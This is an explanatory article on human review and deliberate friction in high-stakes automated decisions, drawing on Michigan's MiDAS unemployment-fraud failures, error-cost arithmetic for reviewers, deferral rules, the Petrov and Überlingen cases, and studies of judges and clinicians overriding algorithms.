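# Human review, automated decisions and deliberate friction when the stakes are high

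## What human review and friction are

Human review means having a person check, approve or overturn a machine's decision about someone. Friction is the time, effort or extra consent required before a decision takes effect. Courts, hospitals, benefit offices and armed forces use both as safeguards when software helps make serious decisions. The two are often used together, which makes them easy to confuse.

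In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The program decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The Wisconsin Law Review reported that the agency laid off many of its staff and let the program run without intervention for nearly two years.

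MiDAS's exact workings are not public, but Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs how it handled fraud cases, based on lawyers and court papers. The program searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged suspected fraud. It sent a questionnaire to an electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which claimants may have had no reason to check, and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter with the charge followed. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money out of wages and tax refunds.

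Class-action plaintiffs alleged that the software accepted an employer's report that a worker had quit, even if the employer had in fact laid the worker off, Undark reported. People who quit are ineligible for benefits, so if a laid-off worker's former employer wrongly reported that she quit, the software would refuse her claim. What happens next depends on whether a person is involved in the process, and at what point.

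### One refused claim, four arrangements

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Suppose software wrongly rejects a woman's application for benefits. People wrote the eligibility rule and bought the software, but nobody looked at her case. Her payments don't start, and the mistake lasts until something outside the system prompts a correction.

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. In an unemployment claim, for example, a caseworker can see that the employer reported a resignation while the claimant reported a layoff, and can call the employer. The claim waits during this review, so a backlog hurts the claimant. The caseworker can work only with what the screen shows. If it shows "ineligible: voluntary quit" and leaves out the claimant's account, the caseworker will probably approve the denial quickly and wrongly.

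With a human on the loop, the machine acts and a person watches and can step in. The refusal goes out, and a supervisor may reverse it if something draws attention to it. Unlike the caseworker, the supervisor can see patterns across cases. Four hundred refusals in a week that all rest on an employer's unconfirmed report look strange in a list, even though each looks ordinary in its own file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends giving people in this role "stop-the-line" authority, a formal right to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal.

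Finally, a person may hear appeals after a refusal has taken effect. A human then reviews the refusal only if the claimant appeals, which requires her to learn of the decision, understand the ground for it, find evidence and meet the deadline. Michigan offered appeals all along, but the state's auditor concluded in 2016 that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it had accused them, as FOX 17 reported. An unexplained charge is hard to rebut. Appeals also reach only the errors that people contest, and an agency's records don't distinguish claimants who gave up from those who had no case.

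One difference between these arrangements is what happens if no human acts. No decision takes effect where a person must approve it, while in the other three arrangements the refusal stands.

Writers use these terms differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply "human in the loop" to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, even someone with little or no power over it. Their definition therefore includes many people whom others would place "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, and so tends to learn late about harm to individuals.

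In August 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency stopped adjudicating fraud automatically and left the findings to trained staff, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A state review found that 93% of the automatically adjudicated cases were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported, after officials had re-examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Crootof and colleagues compare this with fraud findings in which a human reviewer had taken part, which were still wrong 44% of the time. The gap is large, but it is a weak basis for estimating what the reviewers added, because this was not an experiment and the cases that reached a person may have differed from the start.

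Review is nominal when it exists on paper but could not change the decision in practice, even if a person signs the file. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which is a form of automation bias. Review is also nominal when the reviewer lacks authority. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

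### What makes a decision high-stakes

"High stakes" combines three features that don't always occur together. Severity is how much harm a wrong decision does to the person it affects. Irreversibility is how much of that harm remains after someone corrects the decision. The third feature is the number of people exposed to the same mistake.

A wrongly frozen bank account may leave a household without money for food for a week, which is severe but mostly reversible once the account reopens. If software discards a job application and someone else gets the job, the harm may be modest but permanent. An error in a pension formula might cost each pensioner a few pounds but affect a million of them. A mistaken air strike is severe and irreversible, even if the error behind it never recurs.

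The Michigan agency billed people it accused of fraud about five times their original benefit, Undark reported, because it added fines of 400% plus interest to the repayment. Ford School STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, reported that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The settlement refunds more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed, but claimants had already spent years without the money.

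Many of those 40,000 errors had common causes. The State of Michigan disclosed that the agency reversed 47.5% of a batch of 14,454 fraud findings it re-examined in 2017, and that 72% of the reversals involved averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no wages for the remaining eight. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so all eight truthful reports look false. The same would happen to anyone with a similar work history. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a major glitch in importing data, so that the program often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

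The three features are worth separating because they call for different safeguards. An appeal can repair a reversible harm if it comes quickly, but it is nearly useless against an irreversible one, where any check has to come before the decision takes effect. A mistake that affects thousands of people calls for someone who can see the pattern across cases, which a caseworker with one file usually can't. Official scoring schemes capture some of these differences. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how Canada's federal government sorts automated systems into four impact levels by reversibility, duration, the vulnerability of those affected and the recourse they have, and requires a human in the loop at the highest level. Those four factors cover how severely a decision affects people, but not how many people one fault will reach.

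### What the person is there to do

Calls for human oversight often leave the human's job undefined. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They found that this literature tends to invoke oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Crootof and colleagues had already advised policymakers to name the person's role first and then ask what the person needs to fill it. Most of the argument about high-stakes decisions concerns five of the nine roles they list.

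The most familiar purpose of human review is to correct errors. Sometimes the output is false, as with the employer's wrong box. Sometimes it is sound as a general rule but wrong for the person concerned. For example, a program may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. And sometimes the output reproduces a bias in the data. In each case the reviewer needs the power to change the result. According to the EDPS, if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should not be running it yet.

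To give reasons for a decision, a person needs to understand how the machine reached its result but doesn't need the power to change it. If the reason is "We refused you because your employer reported that you quit", the claimant knows exactly what to dispute. But someone who had no part in the decision can usually think of a plausible reason for it, and the claimant may then spend her appeal arguing against a rationalisation.

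Taking responsibility means that someone answers for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues consider this legitimate when the person had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. When the person lacked them, they use M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built and bought it. Their example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, which removed safeguards without his knowledge. The Navy charged him with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system.

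Respect for the person is harder to define. On a strong view, letting a machine make a serious decision about someone treats them as a bundle of data, and having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. On a weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the human shows respect by doing something useful, such as hearing about circumstances missing from the data or letting the claimant respond.

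The last of the five roles is to slow things down, which can help because people are slow and many harms come from speed. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require human approval of each trade. The delay would achieve the regulator's aim even if the approver had no special insight. Their four remaining roles are to take over when the machine fails, to serve as proof that somebody did something, to preserve a job, and to connect users to the system.

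A human reviewer who succeeds in one role may fail in another. Crootof and colleagues illustrate powerlessness with a motor vehicle office clerk who can only tell a frustrated driver "that's all the computer will let me do". If that clerk were kind and well informed, she could give reasons and treat people with respect without correcting a single error. A back-office auditor may be excellent at correcting wrong refusals but explain nothing to the claimants, who never learn that he exists.

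This is why people can argue over whether a human "adds value" without resolving the question. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The kind clerk fails that test, though someone who cares mainly about dignity could reasonably want to keep her. The roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues accept that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, which they doubt, the need to give reasons and respect dignity might still be grounds for keeping the judge at the centre of sentencing. These concerns don't arise when an automated defence system shoots down incoming missiles, since a missile has no claim to a human decision. Crootof and colleagues also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to justify human involvement as a way to catch errors, which hides the obvious alternative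 of building a better algorithm.

### Friction without review, and review without friction

Because a reviewer usually takes some time, review tends to bring friction with it. Either can exist alone.

A compulsory waiting period with no reviewer is pure friction. Michigan's 30 days between the fraud charge and the first deduction came close to this, because most cases from 2013 to 2015 had no human review at any stage, as the agency later acknowledged, according to Undark. The month gave the accused a chance to act, but it only delayed the deductions for anyone who had not understood the letter.

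An instant human approval adds consent but almost no delay. A caseworker who clicks "approve" the moment a refusal appears on the screen has satisfied the rule that a person must consent, but the decision takes effect about as fast as it would have with nobody there. Organisations can deliberately make time for review. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and, for high-stakes decisions, independent checks by more than one person, which add both another judgement and another consent.

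Administrative burden is friction that harms the person subject to it more than it protects anyone, so a requirement can't be judged a burden from its form alone. An identity check that takes a claimant an hour may be worth it when organised criminals are filing false claims. By 2021, international fraud rings were targeting unemployment agencies across the United States, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). The same check would be a burden if it stopped no fraud and drove eligible people away. The people who design a form rarely have to fill it in, and disputes about whether it is a burden are partly about facts.

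The MiDAS questionnaire looks like a burden by almost any measure. The agency sent it to a mailbox that people had no reason to check and gave them ten days to answer, which did little to help it tell fraud from honesty. Missing the deadline could cost a claimant several times her benefits. The friction was in the wrong place, because the agency could accuse someone with almost no effort while the accused had to work to clear themselves.

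In the later re-examination, after the US Department of Labor disallowed wage averaging, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown of wages. The State of Michigan acknowledged that employers often failed to do so. An employer's failure to respond therefore helped the claimant, whereas under MiDAS a claimant's failure to respond had counted against the claimant.

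## When review lowers the expected harm

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistake, but can also turn a right decision into a wrong one. Michigan's fraud software was wrong so often that almost anyone who looked at the files would have helped. When a machine is usually right, even a fairly careful reviewer can add more errors than she removes.

### Counting the errors

Whether review reduces the number of errors depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate, f, is the share of the machine's right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In an average case, review removes c·e errors and adds f·(1−e), so it helps only if

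c·e > f·(1−e)

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 claims with an error rate of 10%, and a reviewer checks them all. She catches 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overrides 5% of the right ones. Of the machine's 1,000 errors, she corrects 600 and misses 400. She also changes 450 of the 9,000 right decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 850 errors. The review reduces the total by 150 errors, a small improvement for 10,000 reviews.

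Now suppose the office buys better software, with an error rate of 2%. The machine makes 200 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 120 and misses 80. But she also wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 490 errors. The total is now 570, nearly three times as many as the machine would make alone. Her catch rate (c, 60%) and wrong-override rate (f, 5%) are the same as before, but at those rates review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above f/(c+f), or about 7.7%.

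*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) states the same condition in terms of accuracy: sending a set of cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on those cases. In the first example, 91.5% of the reviewer's final decisions are right, compared with 90% of the machine's. In the second, the figures are 94.3% for the reviewer and 98% for the machine.

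One objection is that a sensible reviewer would notice that the new software was better and override it less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this in a mathematical model. If the reviewer combines her own information with the machine's output perfectly, full automation is never the best choice. But if she forgets that they rely on some of the same evidence, and so counts it twice, a sufficiently capable machine does better without her. In the office with the 2% error rate, review would reduce total errors only if she brought her wrong-override rate below about 1.2% while still catching 60% of the software's errors.

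She could try to do this by demanding stronger evidence before she overrides. Ma and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of a stricter standard in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, although they studied AI models, not people. Three models answered 150 competition mathematics questions by majority vote over 16 attempts. The same models then wrote eight programs per question, and a new answer replaced the vote if enough programs agreed on it. When five had to agree, the overrides corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and spoiled 0.67. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. A stricter standard can also discard useful corrections. When all eight had to agree, the programs changed the vote on only eight questions.

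Most organisations would need better records to do this calculation for their own staff. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends recording separately the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change and the cases they pass on as unresolved. A log that only counts overrides would be misleading. In the second example, it would show 610 interventions, which looks like vigilance, but only 120 of them improved the decision.

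### Adding the costs

Two errors rarely cost the same. Let L be the cost of a machine error that nobody corrects, M the cost of a wrong override, and k the cost of review and delay per case. Review then pays if

e·c·L > (1−e)·f·M + k

At the 2% error rate, the reviewer prevents 120 machine errors but makes 490 wrong overrides. Even without counting her time, review is worthwhile only if an uncorrected machine error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong override. That could easily be true of fraud accusations, if billing an innocent claimant does far more harm than letting a guilty one go. It is less likely in tumour detection, where a wrong override can mean that a doctor dismisses a tumour the program correctly spotted.

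The harm from an error can also depend on which output the machine gave. Yu and colleagues studied software that predicts whether a river will be dangerously warm for salmon. Their illustrative scenario assigns a loss of 100 units to a missed warm day, three to a false alarm, and one to a review. A perfect reviewer should then check a prediction of "safe" whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction of "danger" only when that chance is above 33%. An office where wrongful refusals do far more harm than wrongful approvals might review every refusal and hardly any approvals.

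The cost k can determine whether review is worthwhile even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where a full check takes 27 minutes and an escaped error loses ten hours. If the check catches everything, it saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. A fallible reviewer reduces the benefit. Suppose every error in the claims office costs $1,000, however it arises. At the 10% error rate, review prevents a net 150 errors, worth $150,000, or $15 per case, which is probably less than the cost of half an hour of a caseworker's time.

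Besides wages, k includes delay. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewer time as scarce, so each minute spent on one case delays the others in the queue. The more congested the queue, the riskier a case must be before checking it is worth the delay. In a benefit office, that delay falls on claimants whose own cases may have been straightforward.

### Sending only the doubtful cases

The obvious remedy is to stop reviewing cases that the machine almost certainly got right. Suppose the better software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 claims as doubtful, and these contain 120 of its 200 errors. The reviewer sees only those claims. She corrects 72 of the errors, misses 48, and wrongly overrides 44 of the 880 correct decisions. The other 80 errors are in claims she never sees, so 172 decisions are wrong in the end.

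| Arrangement | Machine errors | Corrected | Missed or unseen | Wrong overrides | Final errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% error rate, all cases reviewed | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| 2% error rate, all cases reviewed | 200 | 120 | 80 | 490 | 570 |
| 2% error rate, only doubtful cases reviewed | 200 | 72 | 128 | 44 | 172 |

Routing works here because 12% of the doubtful decisions are wrong, above the 7.7% break-even point, while only 0.9% of the other 9,000 are. If the reviewer also checked those, she would correct another 48 errors but introduce 446. That would be worth doing only if a missed error did more than nine times as much harm as a wrong override, even before counting the cost of 9,000 extra reviews.

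The classic version of this policy is Chow's rule, or the reject option, which C. K. Chow set out in 1970. The machine decides a case only if it is likely enough to be right, and otherwise passes the case on. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with passing a case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which passing a case on is a fifth as bad as an error, so the machine should decide only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

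Chow's rule is based on the machine's uncertainty and doesn't consider whether a person would do any better. An illegible scan may be as hard for the reviewer as for the machine, but the reviewer may be able to resolve a conflict between two dates with one phone call. Learning to defer tries to account for this by also modelling the human's likely errors. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

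A simpler method can work better than a more elaborate one. In the salmon study, Chow's rule sent 31% of days to review, with an average cost of 0.416 units a day. A separately trained estimate of the machine's errors was slightly better at ranking doubtful cases, but it sent 44% of days to review and had an average cost of 0.567. Two learning-to-defer methods had costs above one unit a day.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested how well routing can separate good answers from bad ones. They used a small language model that answered mostly reading-comprehension questions and got 19% wrong. They trained a scorer on the model's internal states to predict which answers were correct. The scorer could release 62% of answers without review at 95% accuracy, and 43% of the answers left for review were wrong. This division would be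 useful to the reviewer in the claims office because the 7.7% break-even point lies between the two groups' error rates. But on six unfamiliar datasets, the share that the scorer could release at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even after the researchers reset the threshold, so an office can't assume that last year's threshold will suit this year's claims.

Routing may also change how the reviewer behaves. The calculation above assumed that she would still catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 5% of right decisions when she saw only doubtful cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to question that. In the study, 259 clinicians treated patients with respiratory failure in written case studies. For diagnoses on which the AI was usually wrong, they made the right treatment decision 62% of the time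 without AI, 50% when they saw its wrong predictions, and 55% when the system withheld those predictions and told them that it was deferring to them.

But the clinicians who received the deferral message failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when there was no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though the researchers had told them it didn't mean that. This was an online exercise, and clinicians with real patients might be more careful. Still, the result gives designers reason to doubt that people will judge a deferred case exactly as they would have without AI.

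Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a lending model is often less certain about groups with thin or incomplete credit histories. If uncertain cases go to human review, applicants from those groups would wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. The extra review might protect them from a bad prediction, but it would also put them through a different process from other applicants with similar finances.

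### Errors the machine makes with confidence

Routing can't correct errors that the machine makes with confidence, because those cases never reach the reviewer. In the claims office, 80 of the 200 errors are of this kind. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, about 3% of all answers were wrong and passed without review, which was roughly one in six of the model's errors.

Chow's rule is optimal when the machine's probabilities are exactly right, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says this is impossible in practice. Some faults also don't make the machine's output any less certain. Michigan's software, for example, applied the wrong method to the figures it had when it averaged wages over a quarter, and nothing in the arithmetic would have marked the result as uncertain.

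Asking a language model how confident it is is a particularly weak safeguard. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked chatbots to decide legal cases and rate their confidence out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong answer rated nine or more in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity AI in 15.0%, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. Alves and Vermeersch found that their small model's stated confidence couldn't be used to pick out any group of answers that was at least 90% accurate, although the scorer trained on the model's internal states did much better.

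The best defence is to also review some of the cases the AI is confident about. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when unflagged cases also received ordinary review. Flagging more of the detectable errors wouldn't have closed the gap completely, because there were some types of error the AI couldn't detect.

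In the claims office, a random sample of 500 high-confidence decisions would contain only four or five errors, and the reviewer might catch three. Correcting those barely changes the total. The check is worth doing mainly because one of the three may reveal a fault that affects many other claims.

### Petrov, Überlingen and the rare catastrophe

Some defenders of human control would object to judging reviewers by the number of mistakes they make, because a person who makes hundreds of small mistakes may still be worth having if he prevents one catastrophe.

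Review can lower the expected harm even when it adds errors. Suppose one of the 200 errors in the claims example would do as much harm as 10,000 ordinary errors. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching it prevents, on average, harm equal to 6,000 ordinary errors, which far outweighs the 370 errors that full review adds. But a wrong override can be catastrophic too. If changing any of 12 correct machine decisions would do the same harm, a 5% chance of overriding each one cancels the whole benefit.

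The usual example of human review preventing harm is Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko reported one missile coming from the United States, and then four more. These were false alarms caused by sunlight on high clouds. Petrov waited for corroborating evidence, which never arrived, instead of immediately passing the warning up the chain of command.

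Following a human instruction instead of an automated one contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on converging courses, and both carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) recounts that the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and a controller's instruction to descend at almost the same time. The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew descended. The DHL crew was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed, and the planes collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

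The likelihood of a wrong override depended partly on what regulators had told crews to do, so it would be unfair to treat this as simple disobedience by the pilots. The German accident investigators directed their widest criticism at the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide and found the international rules ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US rules gave pilots clear instructions to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller.

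How often alarms are false explains much of why it was right to distrust the machine in one case and wrong in the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missile-warning system gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days and that a real attack comes once every 100,000 days. The system is right on 99.9% of days, yet 100 of every 101 alarms are false. An officer who reviews only alarms therefore faces an error rate of about 99%, far above any plausible break-even point. Petrov's case fits the ordinary condition for useful review quite well, as long as the error rate is calculated over alarms rather than all days.

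Unlike Petrov's alarm, a TCAS instruction responds to another aircraft that is actually nearby, and the units on the two planes coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. A crew that does the opposite can fly into the path of one that obeys. Petrov could wait for more evidence, and waiting did no harm if the alarm was false, but the pilots over Überlingen had only seconds and no option that was safe by default. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, concluded that the system's design left crews no procedure except to follow the instruction.

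There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines planes carrying 677 people received TCAS instructions, and a trainee controller gave one of them a conflicting order. Albright reports that the planes missed each other by 35 feet. Law (2002) described seven other incidents in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, a safety notice prepared for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. In five, crews responded inadequately to the automatic instruction and made the situation less safe. In the other two, following it greatly improved safety. Safety bulletins pick instructive incidents, so these counts don't show how often each outcome occurs, but they suggest that Überlingen was not a freak event.

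### Why remembered rescues are a biased sample

Famous cases are a poor way to judge whether people or machines do better, because cases become famous for reasons that have little to do with how often they happen. When a crew follows a correct TCAS instruction, the two planes pass each other and there is nothing to report. When a pilot wrongly ignores one and happens to miss the other aircraft, the mistake may appear only in an incident file. In a benefits office, nobody may learn that a rejected recommendation was right.

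The selection effect is more extreme for nuclear war. If an officer had relayed a false alarm and a war had followed, there might be nobody left to write its history. The false alarms we know about are ones that somebody or something stopped. We would expect to see such a record whether reviewers were very reliable or the world had been lucky a few times.

The benefit of a particular intervention is also hard to measure. The decision to launch missiles was not Petrov's, and if he had passed on the warning, his superiors might have doubted it too. His caution reduced the chance of a nuclear strike by an unknown amount, so it's a mistake to credit him with preventing all the harm of a war, as if the war would otherwise have been certain.

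An organisation can't get the missing numbers from ordinary experience. As Lonkar stresses, seeing no errors doesn't show that the risk is zero. If 10,000 independent cases pass without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. An organisation that has seen no catastrophes also has very little evidence about how well its reviewers would handle one.

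An organization can learn more from drills in which it plants errors and counts how many the reviewers catch. The drills also need correct outputs, including real emergencies, because otherwise an officer who dismissed every alarm would get a perfect score.

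## What happened where people could overrule an algorithm

Review reduces errors only if reviewers can tell a machine's mistakes from its correct decisions. Researchers have tested whether they can in courts, clinics, a child-welfare office and many online experiments. People often do worse than the algorithm they can overrule, though some do better, usually because they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

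### Simple rules and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of experts who studied a case with those of formulas that used a few facts about it. The predictions were about things like whether a prisoner would break parole. Meehl found about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, and in all but one the formula was at least roughly as accurate as the experts.

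*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview data, which casts some doubt on the idea that meeting people reveals what a file leaves out.

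A formula has the advantage of weighing the same facts the same way every time. Experts' reasoning may also be simpler than it feels to them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton that accurately modelled British judges' bail decisions with decision trees using only a few facts. If judges are mostly applying a short rule of their own, a formula tested on thousands of cases may well do the same job better.

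Meehl also gave the classic example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would trust the doctor over the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but a broken leg would obviously keep him from going.

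This exception is easy to abuse. Suppose a friend overrules the formula on 101 evenings when it predicts a cinema trip, once because of the broken leg and 100 times because the professor looked tired. He may have felt just as sure about the tiredness as about the leg, but tiredness turns out to make no difference. He corrects about 11 wrong predictions and makes about 90 correct ones wrong.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives another reason to override an algorithm, that its data may be wrong. A caseworker who learns that an employer misreported a layoff as a resignation can correctly override the software even if she is no better than it is at weighing evidence.

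### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Studies of people working with AI can look encouraging or discouraging depending on the comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever was better alone.

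The table gives their results as Hedges' g, which expresses each difference as a number of standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
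| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Compared with simply accepting the AI's answers, human involvement lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points in the hotel task and raised it by 17 in the bird task.

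Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Malone makes the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. If it is right, it weakens the usual argument for human review. AI has improved a lot since mid-2023, so it probably now beats the person checking it on more tasks. Adding a person lowered accuracy on tasks of that kind.

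A human and an AI working together don't always need to beat the better of the two working alone. If the law requires a human decision, the office can't choose the AI alone, so the relevant question is whether the AI helps the human. The office may also not know in advance whether the human or the AI is better. The results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers chose may not resemble the way organisations use AI.

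Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues think this may be because participants had little chance to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, 2026). They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

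When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback, the combination did worse (g = −0.31). This makes sense, because an explanation can't help someone judge an AI's reliability if they never find out when it was wrong. But the positive result is based on only 24 results, and its confidence interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways.

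Berger and colleagues may be right, but people in many high-stakes jobs get poor feedback on their decisions. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns how that person would have behaved if released.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

This is also a problem for researchers, who call it the selective labels problem. They can see whether released defendants missed court or were arrested again, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. If a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, researchers can't directly tell which decision was right.

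*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which doesn't make her worse at predicting. To separate leniency from predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

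To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers could see from her cases how that whole group behaved, including the people a stricter judge would have jailed. Where judges released fewer people, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates and extended the line to the point where everyone goes free.

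An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. The judges jailed about one defendant in six, yet the misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody.

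These results depend on the extended line. Without it, the jailed defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. It was 91% when they weighted offences by their cost to society, so a focus on the most serious crimes doesn't explain the result. The journal version by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang keeps the 90% figure.

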